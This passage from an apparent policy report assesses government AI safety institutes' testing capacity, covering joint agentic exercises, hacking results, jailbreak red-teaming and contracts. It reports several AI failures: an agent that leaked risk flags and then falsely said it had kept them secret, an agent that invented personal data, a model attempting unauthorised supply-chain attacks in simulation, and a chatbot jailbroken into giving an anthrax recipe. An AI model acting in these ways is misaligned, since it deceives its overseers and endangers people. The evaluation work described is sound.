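| South Korea's scenarios, model B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| South Korea's scenarios, model C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

Baek and colleagues emphasise that the scores still varied despite their efforts to align the two environments. But in five of the six pairs, the two scores are within five points of each other, much closer than in the first round. Better coordination may not be the only reason, since the models and some of the scenarios had also changed. In the sixth pair, model B on Singapore's scenarios, the scores differ by 23 points, which is enough to change a conclusion about whether that model is fit for use.

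In one run, a customer service agent concluded that it must not tell a customer about internal risk flags, revealed them anyway, and then wrote that it had kept them secret. To catch such cases, the institutes wrote five to 15 yes-or-no criteria for each task and had the machine judge check what the agent had actually sent. In the first round, people who reviewed a tenth of the runs still disagreed with the judge on 18% of safety criteria, compared with 6–7% of correctness criteria. Singapore described writing good criteria as time-consuming. A member that joins only to run the finished test avoids that work.

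This exercise is the best evidence so far that the South Korean institute can build and run an agentic test. Its staff wrote half the scenarios and connected the agents to realistic versions of workplace software, such as a code repository, a browser and a messaging service. The paper has four authors from each institute, though others may have helped. All the tasks concern data leaks, so they are weak evidence that either institute could test for serious hacking ability.

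### Who did what

The table covers the Network's own three exercises, numbered 1 for the pilot, 2 for the multilingual exercise (including its hacking part) and 3 for the agentic exercise. A dash means the reports record no such role.

| Institute | Led or set methods | Added tasks, code or variations | Ran models | Translated or annotated | Analysed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | – | 1, 2, 3 |
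| Singapore | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| US | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | 1, 2 |
| Japan | 2 | – | 2 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| France | – | 2, 3 | 3 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| South Korea | – | 3 | 3 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Canada | – | – | – | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Kenya | – | 3 | – | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |

The reports do not list anyone as a mere observer. The closest were the seven members that gave unspecified input on the pilot, and the US centre and the EU AI Office, which contributed only comments and analysis to the multilingual exercise. The US centre did not take part in the agentic exercise, but the testers used its version of Cybench, so its absence does not mean that it lacked the necessary skills.

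The reports rarely mention who supplied the computing. The members that ran models presumably paid for it or used machines they already had. France ran the full set of leak and fraud tasks on a model it hosted itself and used its own instructions for the machine judge. South Korea tested 11 temperature settings and six open-weight models, running each five times. If every run covered all 156 tasks in one language, South Korea made 13,260 attempts, almost five times as many as in Singapore's main test.

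The French and South Korean runs are good evidence that both institutes had engineers and machines available in 2025. They are weaker evidence of independence, because both started from tasks and tools that Singapore had assembled, and South Korea also used the same machine judges as Singapore.

Japan led the language tests with Singapore and repeated them on its own system, but it had a smaller role in the agentic exercise, where it translated, annotated and checked other members' annotations. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) names Japan among the leaders of that exercise, but Seah and colleagues name only Singapore and the UK. The smaller role fits the Cabinet Office's finding in April 2026 that the Japanese institute lacked the resources to carry out evaluations.

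Kenya contributed more to the agentic exercise than to the multilingual one. In the multilingual exercise it annotated and analysed the Kiswahili answers. In the agentic exercise it also wrote ten tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, along with the tools they needed. Some of the tasks featured the Kenyan telephone company Safaricom and its payment service M-Pesa, which Singapore replaced with Indian equivalents for the Hindi version. But Singapore ran Kenya's tasks and set the rules for scoring them. Adan and colleagues point out that four members without a leading role contributed substantially to the design, and that Kenya was the only one of the four that did not run models.

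They also credit Kenya with a permanent evaluation team. That is hard to reconcile with the government's proposal, more than a year later, to found an institute. The same four Kenyans do appear in both 2025 reports, so the country had at least a small group with experience of this work. It is unclear who employs them or how much time they can give to it.

Canada is the more surprising case, because it is a rich country with strong AI research. Adan and colleagues count nine Canadian contributors to the agentic exercise, more than from South Korea or France. The Canadians worked on Farsi and on the hacking transcripts but did not run models. It is unclear from the documents whether Canada chose that role or had no alternative.

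The price of computing probably does not explain it. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, the 2,380 standard hacking attempts could use at most 5.95 billion tokens, which would cost less than $2,800 at GLM-5.2's 2026 price of about $46 per 100 million tokens. Prices were different in 2025, and hosting a model takes more work than buying access to one. Still, a shortage of engineers with time to spare, or an agreed division of labour, seems a likelier reason.

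The lists of contributors also give a rough idea of team sizes where governments publish no staff figures, although they are not counts of full-time staff. Singapore had 12 people in each of the 2025 exercises, 15 different people in all, and the same seven South Koreans took part in both. Australia's participation shows that a government can run tests before it founds an institute, if it can borrow people with the right skills. Australia had no institute at the time of the agentic exercise but had the most contributors, with 14. For the multilingual exercise, it drew on researchers from Data61, part of the national science agency, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

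### How much work a language takes

Translation and annotation are the easiest roles for a small institute to fill, but they still take a lot of time. In the multilingual exercise, running a full set of 699 prompts on two models produced 1,398 answers per language. One person spending two minutes on each answer would need about 47 hours to judge them all, and having a second person check the difficult cases would take more time.

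The agentic exercise produced only 312 transcripts per language, but each included the agent's reasoning, tool use and final answer. Annotators had to choose among several kinds of pass and failure and assess whether the agent invented facts, contradicted itself or switched language. At 15 minutes per transcript, annotation would take 78 hours per language, in addition to the time needed to translate and check 156 tasks and 132 tools.

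The annotators also need some technical knowledge. Canada found that mixing Farsi, which is written from right to left, with program code made the tools much harder to check. It machine-translated the text, then had one native speaker correct it and another review it. A university language department could help with the translation, but it would also need someone who could tell whether an agent had refused a request or failed to operate a tool.

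Other members cannot easily replace this contribution, especially in languages where machine judges are unreliable. With more computing power, Singapore could have run the Kiswahili tasks more times, but it would still have needed Kiswahili speakers to judge the results.

### What the exercises leave untested

Members took part voluntarily and could choose work that suited them, so the division of labour does not show which members were most capable. Adan and colleagues caution that the reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than that of other members, and that members may have played roles the reports do not mention.

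The participants wrote the reports themselves, and their figures do not always agree. The Canadian analysts give the larger agent's pass rate in English as 57%, while the French analysts give it as 60%. In the detailed results of the hacking tests, the stronger model did worse at higher temperatures, but the list of key findings attributes the decline to the weaker model. These inconsistencies do not affect the record of who did what, but they suggest that nobody outside the group checked the reports closely.

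The pilot, the multilingual exercise and the hacking tests all used open-weight models, and none of the reports mentions an unreleased model or special access from a developer. The exercises therefore provide no evidence of whether a small institute could persuade a company to let it test a new model early, or could protect the company's secrets if it got that access.

The tasks were also less ambitious than those the best-equipped institutes now attempt. None of the three exercises tested whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. The hacking tasks were public and had small token budgets, and the leak and fraud tasks used simulated tools that some agents recognised as artificial. At least one agent made up personal data for a false application while advising the user to treat such "simulations" responsibly.

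Adan and colleagues recommend that organisers give every participant direct access to the models and let each one lead at least one part of an exercise. Kenya, for example, could run its own fraud tasks and decide how to score them. Organisers would have to spend time helping inexperienced teams set up software and find faults, as the three leaders of the pilot did for one another. This approach would also show which members can run a test themselves, which is clear for only some of them from the published exercises.

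## Published test reports: what each institute has done alone

The UK institute and the US centre have published agentic tests of models that were not publicly available at the time. No other institute is known to have done this. Singapore and South Korea have jointly tested agents, and Japan has compared how well two models write code for cyberattacks. France, Canada and Kenya have no confirmed test reports of their own.

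### A four-step scale

A published report is good evidence that an institute can do a certain kind of work, because the institute has done it at least once. This work ranges from advising on testing to running tests that need a developer's permission.

| Step | Published work | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Guidance only | People who understand testing |
| 2 | Question-and-answer tests | An engineer and access to a model |
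| 3 | Agentic tests on open-weight models | Sandboxes, a scaffold and people to read transcripts |
| 4 | Agentic tests on unreleased models | The same, plus a developer's consent |

A closed model that anyone can pay to use counts at step 3, because testing it takes no special permission. A model that a company has announced but shares with only a few organisations counts as unreleased.

| Institute | Most demanding published test | Step alone | Step with partners |
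|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Attacks on simulated company networks, including by Claude Mythos Preview | 4 | 4 |
| US | Hacking tests of Mythos Preview, in a report on GLM-5.2 | 4 | 4 |
| Japan | GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 writing code for cyberattacks | 2 or 3 | 2 |
| South Korea | Data leaks by office agents, with Singapore | Unconfirmed | 3 |
| Singapore | Data leaks by office agents, with South Korea | Unconfirmed | 3 |
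| France | Leak and fraud tasks in a joint exercise | 1 | 3 |
| Canada | Advice on what evaluators should disclose | 1 | No model runs |
| Kenya | None confirmed | None confirmed | No model runs |

The grades for the six smaller bodies are minimums, because a host body may have published a test in Japanese, Korean or French under its own name.

### The UK institute

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public because it feared the model could find and exploit flaws in networks around the world. The UK institute (AISI) published its findings six days later, The New York Times reported. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, using up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Before April 2025, no model could complete any task at that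 level.

The institute also ran Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a 32-step test that starts with exploring a simulated company network and ends with taking it over completely. The table combines these results with later ones, including some from a joint test with the US centre. A dash means there is no confirmed figure.

| Model | Simulated network | Complete attacks | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
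| Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 | 16 of 32 |
| Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 22 of 32 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | – |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | – | 11 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 17 of 32 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | – |
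| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | Every completed run | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | – |

Ten attempts are enough to show that an attack is possible but not to measure its success rate precisely. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally capable, chance alone would produce a gap at least as wide as 3 successes against 6 about 37% of the time. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower, a network with industrial control systems, is better evidence of improvement. The first version had never completed that attack, but it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so its attempts didn't test its ability to attack the industrial ones. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* notes that a later version of the same model can noticeably change an estimate of what the best models can do. An institute that tests each model only once, at launch, would miss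 such a change.

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower have no active defenders, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm. The tester also gives the model network access at the start. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks, but it did not conclude that the model could break into well-defended ones.

The institute's shorter tasks were also becoming too easy. Only six would take a human expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. The institute had timed human experts on just over a third of its shorter tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.

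AISI therefore built harder networks in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes the hardest so far. Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. Its design also went through a security review, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Two OpenAI models nevertheless found ways through that the institute had not intended. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. If its true success rate were 75%, it would have had about a 3% chance of doing so.

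The institute had switched off the models' hacking safeguards, so the result does not show what an ordinary customer could do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start and that no security team was watching the network. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing. At that price, all 12 runs would cost $600, which even the smallest institute could afford. But few institutes could design a realistic network, have specialists review its security and persuade OpenAI to provide a model without its safeguards.

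The UK institute also tests whether models misbehave when nobody asks them to. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, staff gave it hacking evaluations and watched for attacks on targets outside the exercise. They used Petri, a tool in which other language models simulate the whole environment, so nothing GPT-6 Astra did could affect a real system. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attempted unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or a supplier that they trust. Simulation avoids the work of building a network, but the model may notice that the environment is artificial.

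AISI has also studied abilities other than hacking. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, draws on two years of research on more than 30 systems, including their abilities in chemistry and biology. That is at least 15 systems a year on average, though the institute may not have run every test on each. DSIT also gives a count of "more than 30" for the period to March 2026.

The AI Security Institute's red team has found ways around the safeguards of every system it has tested. The time needed to find a universal jailbreak, which works for many kinds of forbidden request, rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. In May 2026 The New York Times watched four of the institute's experts use an algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts to a chatbot that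 had refused to explain how to make anthrax. The chatbot eventually gave them a recipe. This work needs less infrastructure than a simulated network, but someone has to judge whether the recipe would work.

### The US centre

The US centre's longest published assessments are of Chinese open-weight models. In an evaluation published on 1 May, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine sets of tasks covering hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It estimated that the model was about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of about two months.

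The estimate uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the model's chance of solving the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

The centre found the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit its results, then put the abilities on a scale where every 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were roughly 13 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro had a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance.

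The centre chose its tests before it knew the results, and two of the nine sets were not public. This makes its estimate more convincing than a developer's selection of favourable scores. But the centre limited most agentic attempts to a million tokens or fewer, which probably lowered every model's score. The UK institute allows up to 50 million tokens on its hardest short tasks, but the two counts are not directly comparable because the US centre weights its tokens.

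CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is better evidence of the centre's range. Staff downloaded the model, ran it on cloud servers under the centre's control and reproduced two of the developer's own results to check that they had set it up correctly. They then tested its hacking ability on two collections:

- ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, has 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model sees a vulnerable version and the patch, and tries to build the most powerful attack it can.
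- CTF-Archive, which the centre developed, has 285 difficult capture-the-flag tasks from an Arizona State University platform.

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |

The centre gets its step 4 grade because of the row for Mythos Preview. It tested the model, which Anthropic had not released to the general public, with the outer layer of safeguards disabled. It published the scores only for comparison in a report about a Chinese model, so a reader looking for American tests of American models could easily miss them.

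The centre also tested whether outsiders could hijack an agent by hiding instructions in its emails, calendar entries or documents. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked on GLM-5.2. When an automated system searched for new attacks, GLM-5.2 withstood them for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed models. It refused most openly malicious hacking questions, but it never refused to help on ten tasks that involved building an attack step by step. Testing it on the questions alone would have made it look safer than it was. The centre wrote the hijacking test and both misuse tests itself, which is evidence of skill that running public benchmarks would not provide.

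### Tests by the two together

In late 2024 the British and American institutes tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and published a joint report on each. Those tests put the US centre at step 4 early, but they are now old, and both institutes have since changed their names and staff.

Their most recent joint report is on Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week later, before Moonshot was due to release the model's parameters. The public could already use the model, so this was a step 3 test. CAISI alone had taken 22 days from GLM-5.2's release to complete its assessment of that model, but that assessment covered far more.

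Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts and reached step 17 on average. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% but never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, which is the most serious outcome. The best models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

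GLM-5.2 also scored 24% on ExploitBench in the joint report, compared with 21.4% in the US centre's report earlier that month. The 2.6-point difference is almost three times the earlier report's margin of error (0.9 points), perhaps because the testers had changed their settings. It would not change the models' ranking, but it is a reason not to read much into gaps of two or three points between reports.

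The report credits both institutes jointly for all the work. The UK institute built The Last Ones, and the US centre had already adapted ExploitBench for its report on GLM-5.2, so each probably contributed the test it knew best.

### Credits in developers' system cards

A system card describes a developer's model, including its abilities, risks and tests. Transformer's contrast between the UK institute, credited with finding several weaknesses, and the US centre, credited with finding none, is based on two cards from 2026, OpenAI's for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable. This is a small sample, and both cards date from before OpenAI released the GPT-6 models. Developers also choose which findings to print. They might leave out American findings because the government wanted them kept secret, or because the centre had measured the model's abilities instead of attacking its safeguards.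 Transformer's own sources said that the US centre was still testing leading models in July, so the absence of credits does not mean that it did no testing.

### The other six

Japan's comparison of GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 is the most demanding test that a smaller institute is known to have done without a foreign partner. It belongs at step 3 if the models took many actions with tools, and at step 2 if they wrote code in a single answer. It is still unclear who did the work. The institute could have designed the test and hired a company to run it, or relied on a national laboratory. The institute's red-teaming guide and its safety guides for companies are step 1 work.

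South Korea and Singapore are easier to credit with in-house work because each used its own software to run the agents in their joint data-leak test. The test belongs at step 3 because the report does not identify the three models tested as unreleased. Neither institute has a confirmed test report of its own, but each produced a full set of results that it could have published alone.

France's own published work is guidance, such as its advice to start with light tests. The French benchmark in the 2025 joint exercise suggests that one of INESIA's members could already run tests at step 2, but the UK institute ran that benchmark. LNE's 1,500 evaluations do not raise the grade either, because they are the laboratory's own work and mostly predate INESIA.

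The Canadian institute's July 2026 post on disclosure is also guidance. The National Research Council has projects on autonomous agents and on benchmarks for AI models, and a published result from either could move Canada up one or two steps. A CIFAR-funded test published by a university team would not change Canada's position, because the institute's own staff would not be involved.

Kenya has neither a test report nor confirmed guidance for testers. The ten fraud tasks it contributed to the 2025 joint exercise were more technical than a guide, but Singapore ran them. Endorsing the Network's shared guidance would not change Kenya's grade, because members can approve a document without having the staff to follow it.

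### What the published record misses

The UK institute shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies, The New York Times reported. It seems very unlikely to publish a detailed test of how well a model can help make a pathogen, so its public record contains far more about hacking than about biology. The published record probably understates the work of the British and American institutes more than that of the others, because those two have the closest ties to security agencies.

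More of the American work is out of public view because the White House halted publication. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, describes the halt as a pause while officials carried out the June executive order. The reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, both Chinese models, still appeared in July, but no assessment devoted to an American model is known to have come out since the order. Testing continued, though. In August the administration was about to brief companies on a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models, and Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the framework would probably mirror evaluations already under way.

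Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of Congress, complained in a letter to the commerce secretary on 13 August that the centre no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the government's AI Action Plan had directed it to study them. The change seems to have begun before the June order. NIST's 2025 *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* covered censorship, but the DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation of May 2026 did not. The centre may have stopped studying the subject for its own reasons, or it may have withheld the results.

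The centre still publishes guidance. On 24 November it requested comments, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on a draft about measuring uplift, the extra help a person gets from an AI system with a task. Judged only on what it has published since August, the centre would rank at step 1, alongside Canada, although its staff had not lost the skills they showed in July.

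Unequal access to models also distorts the grades. The UK institute was the only government body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to test Mythos Preview in April. The Japanese and French institutes could not have published a step 4 test of that model, however skilled their engineers. It is unclear whether other governments asked for access, so they may have been refused, decided not to ask or lacked staff.

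Even the two best-equipped institutes run into this limit. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that Moonshot's hosting arrangements restricted the institutes' tests of Kimi K3 in July, and that the UK institute planned to run its usual set of about 70 short hacking tasks once the parameters were public.

A missing step 3 test is therefore stronger evidence of weakness than a missing step 4 test. Any institute can download GLM-5.2 and run it on free software without permission. An institute that has not published such a test by late 2026 may have kept the results private or chosen other work, but a developer's refusal to give access cannot be the reason.

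## Contracts and agreements: who does the work for the smaller institutes

Japan's institute relies on contractors for much of its technical work, and it is the only smaller institute with a well-documented series of tenders. The South Korean, Singaporean, French, Canadian and Kenyan bodies may have contracts with testing firms, but none are confirmed. All five have relied on other institutes for part of the work in joint tests.

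The UK institute and the US centre buy outside help too, and the UK institute has the largest known testing contract. Contracting alone is therefore weak evidence that an institute lacks skills. A better indicator is whether the institute could specify, check and repeat the work without the contractor.

Institutes turn to others for test software, specialist labour, computing, knowledge of fields such as biology, and access or results that a larger institute already has.

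### Test software

Many testers use Inspect, the UK institute's free framework. The *Inspect* documentation describes built-in components for writing prompts, giving a model tools and having a second model grade the answers. Other programmers can add their own packages, for example to score answers in a new way.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, dropped its own framework after a three-month trial of Inspect. It said Inspect had "features which would take us months to build ourselves", according to the AI Security Institute. METR has built a cloud platform on top of Inspect and contributes code to it. Other government institutions have adopted the software, but the UK institute does not name them. The US centre is at least a partial user, since it built its transcript review tool on Inspect.

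The UK institute gets help in return. More than 240 people have contributed to Inspect's main code, and its creator, JJ Allaire, is a founder of Meridian Labs, which is outside government.

Japan has developed its own test tool but used British work as a reference when planning it. When a bidder for the contract asked how much data the tool would have to handle, IPA, the Japanese institute's host body, referred bidders to Inspect Evals, the UK institute's collection of ready-made tests, in its *一般競争入札（総合評価落札方式）に関する質問及び回答（Q&A）* (2025). Many datasets in that collection have thousands or tens of thousands of items.

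### Specialist labour in Britain and the United States

The UK institute's largest known testing contract is with Rethink Priorities UK, a research organisation, for work on models' hacking skills and ability to act autonomously. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities of AI* (2025) gives a total value of £5 million, twice the initial estimate. The contract attracted 18 bids, 13 of them from small or medium-sized firms.

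Earlier contracts were smaller and often short. In January 2024 the government chose a supplier for hacking tests without an open competition. The contract's value then rose by half, from £195,434 to £293,151, according to Contracts Finder (2024), the government's procurement site. Another contract on Contracts Finder, for red-teaming with human experts, later grew so much that the government had to publish it again on its site for larger contracts, according to DSIT's *Assisted Model Security Red Teaming with Human Experts*.

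In October 2024 the institute hired the company Smarter Society to run a fund for outside tests. The aim was to "massively increase the number of evaluations" available to the institute, according to Contracts Finder (2025). The AI company Faculty worked on descriptions of possible attackers and their methods, according to DSIT's *AISI Safeguard Surveys Partner* (2024). Stotles' *CNI Monitoring*, a procurement website entry, covers RAND Europe's work on AI risks to critical infrastructure.

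| Supplier | Work for the UK institute | Value | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities UK | Research and tests on hacking and autonomy | £5,000,000 | From July 2025 |
| Smarter Society | Running a fund for outside tests | £2,300,000 | October 2024 to March 2025 |
| RAND Europe | Ways to monitor risks to infrastructure | £348,959 | – |
| Faculty | Models of attacks and safeguards | £298,630 | November 2024 to March 2025 |
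| Security contractor | Hacking tests and advice | £293,151 | February to April 2024 |
| Red-teaming contractor | Attacks on models by human experts | £160,750 at first | February to May 2024 |

These contracts total about £8.4 million, roughly an eighth of the institute's budget for 2025/26, but the spending covers several years. The institute's total spending on contracts is higher, because the red-teaming contract grew and the institute has other suppliers.

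Smith (2026) reports in *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* that the US centre looks for outside experts through federal hiring, guest researcher posts and work with non-profits. The centre also has a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software for secure computing between organisations. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* describes their joint research on protecting private information during tests. Such methods could help a developer and a government test a model without either revealing all its secrets.

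### Specialist labour in Japan

The IPA has used tenders at most stages of the Japanese institute's technical work. It first sought research on how to evaluate and red-team different AI systems (IPA, *「多様なAIシステムにおけるAIセーフティの評価方法およびレッドチーミング手法に関する調査研究」に係る一般競争入札*, 2024). By the end of 2024 it was also seeking contractors for automated red-teaming and a test tool. In February 2025 it advertised work on evaluation technology and trials with industry.

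IPA first advertised a contract for the test tool in December 2024. In March 2025 it was answering bidders' questions about a contract with the same name, so the first round had probably failed to produce a contract. IPA published the first version of the tool as open-source software in September 2025, so development was quick once it began.

In a March 2026 tender, IPA sought a different kind of help, mainly with organisation and communication. The contractor would run a task force of 10–20 organisations that would advise on the tool and try it out. It would also organise a public-information event, write reports and make about five explanatory videos. Bidders could earn as many points for their plans to promote the tool as for those to run the task force, and knowledge of red-teaming was desirable but not compulsory.

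Members of the task force are unpaid volunteers. If the testing became too much for them, the contractor could still pay another firm to do some of it, and that firm would not have to be a member.

Other contracts are less directly related to testing. PwC Consulting received ¥41.8 million (about $279,000) to help update Japan's AI guidelines for businesses, according to IPA's *独立行政法人情報処理推進機構の契約に係る情報の公表（令和7年6月分）* (2025). This advice is useful, but it would not help the institute run an agentic test.

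### Computing and model credits

Even the US centre has looked outside government for computing capacity. Hansen's *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews* describes a notice asking companies whether they could host open-weight models for the centre's tests. Hosts would have to set up new models quickly, show that they were running correctly and handle sudden increases in use. NIST also did not want hosts to keep test data, because it could expose secret tasks.

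The notice appeared on 24 February 2026, according to GovernmentContracts' *AI Model Hosting and Inference* (2026). NIST expected to award a contract between April and June, but there is no confirmed winner or price. Because the notice was market research, it does not establish that a company hosted the centre's tests that summer.

Japan's first test tool needed much less computing power. The IPA expected to try it on locally run open models with around 10 billion parameters, about a fortieth the size of the model in the Network's 2024 pilot. Contractors could use larger models, including ones hosted elsewhere. A small default model is adequate for checking that the software works, but testing it provides little evidence about the dangers of the most capable models.

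Institutes can also share computing. *AI Safety Institutes*, an article on the OECD's AI website, reports that an early partnership between Britain and Canada covered computing for safety research and tests, but it does not specify how much Canada could use. Such an arrangement could help Canada host a large open-weight model before its own supercomputer is ready.

Credits for using a company's models are a more awkward form of help. In the clearest case, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million in credits to Britain's new biosecurity laboratory, which is close to the UK institute. There is no confirmed gift of credits to any of the eight institutes.

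### Knowledge held elsewhere

Few AI engineers have the knowledge that dangerous biology and chemistry require. The UK institute pays suppliers to write questions and tasks, draw up marking rules and have human experts attempt the same tasks for comparison. Stotles' *AISI ChemBio* adds that experts grade answers and that the institute gives suppliers detailed guidance on each piece of work. Stotles' *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations* covers a similar project, which includes checking how well automatic graders work.

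Other government agencies can supply secret information as well as technical skill. Smith notes that the US centre works with the intelligence agencies. The UK institute consults the National Cyber Security Centre on its simulated networks, and France could get similar help with hacking from ANSSI, which is already part of INESIA. In Japan, the National Institute of Informatics supplied language-model expertise and some of the Japanese prompts for the 2025 multilingual exercise.

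Small institutes may always depend on outside help in this way, and that would be sensible. A small institute would gain little by employing its own expert on every dangerous pathogen if a public health laboratory could lend one when needed, but it needs someone who can explain to that expert what an AI test must measure.

### Access and results from larger institutes

In the 2025 hacking tests, the UK institute ran the Cybench tasks and Japan's institute used the data to compare the model's performance in Japanese and English, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Japan could therefore study the question without running the model itself. But its analysis depended on the British settings, including a limit of 100 messages per attempt, and any faults in the British runs would affect its results too.

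Memoranda can make such help more regular. The early agreement between Britain and the United States provided for joint tests, staff exchanges and information sharing about risks. Britain has since made agreements with Singapore and Canada, and in May 2026 AISI announced a closer partnership with the Australian institute. None of these agreements has a confirmed clause guaranteeing a smaller institute access to an unreleased model.

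Only the developer can normally grant that access. In May 2026 the US centre signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). Permission to test a model does not automatically allow American staff to share it with Canada or Kenya. They could share the results more easily, if the developer and the government agreed.

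The table gives the main documented partners of the smaller institutes. A dash means that there is no confirmed sum.

| Institute | Partner | Help | Sum | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | PwC Consulting | Updating business guidelines | ¥41.8m | June 2025 |
| Japan | Task-force contractor | Industry advice on the test tool | – | Until November 2026 |
| Japan | Anthropic, OpenAI | Cooperation memoranda | – | October 2025, May 2026 |
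| South Korea | Singaporean institute | Half the scenarios and a second set of runs | – | 2026 |
| Singapore | South Korean institute | Half the scenarios and a second set of runs | – | 2026 |
| France | UK institute | Running a French set of prompts | – | 2025 |
| Canada | CIFAR | Grants to outside researchers | C$27m | Five years from 2024 |
| Canada | UK institute | Testing expertise, possible staff exchanges | – | Renewed October 2026 |
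| Kenya | Singaporean institute | Running ten Kenyan fraud tasks | – | 2025 |

### Could the institute manage without its partner?

An institute can specify a test if its staff can write down the risk, the tasks, the settings and the scoring rule before a contractor starts. It can check the test if its staff can find faults in the contractor's work, which takes less labour than redoing it. For example, if ten of the 100 tasks a contractor delivers are broken, staff who try 20 tasks at random have about a 90% chance of finding at least one broken task.

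Repeating a test is harder, because the institute needs more than the finished report. It needs the code, the data, the right to use both, and someone who can run the test on a new model after the contractor has left.

| Institute | Specify | Check | Repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Yes | Yes for hacking, probably for biology | Yes for hacking |
| US | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it can rent machines |
| Japan | Yes for text tests | Yes for the software | Probably for text tests |
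| South Korea | Yes for data leaks | Yes | Yes for data leaks |
| Singapore | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| France | Yes | Yes | Yes for leak and fraud tests |
| Canada | Unconfirmed | Yes for transcripts | Unconfirmed |
| Kenya | Yes for fraud tasks | Yes in Kiswahili | Unconfirmed |

These judgements depend on what each institute has demonstrated, so "unconfirmed" does not mean that it would fail.

The UK institute does well on hacking because it has built and run its own tests alongside those it buys. On biology, it can run a supplier's questions on each new model, but it may need the supplier's experts again if it changes the questions or wants a new human comparison. The US centre showed it could check an open-weight set-up by reproducing two of GLM-5.2's published results.

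Although Japan's IPA relied on contractors, someone there evidently knew what to ask for. Its answers to bidders covered technical points such as keeping the tested model separate from other users' models and testing whole AI systems as well as models alone. It also wanted all the source code and planned to operate unfinished versions of the tool in-house. But when a bidder asked whether the IPA's project lead would have the authority to make decisions, the IPA replied only that it was arranging a suitable team.

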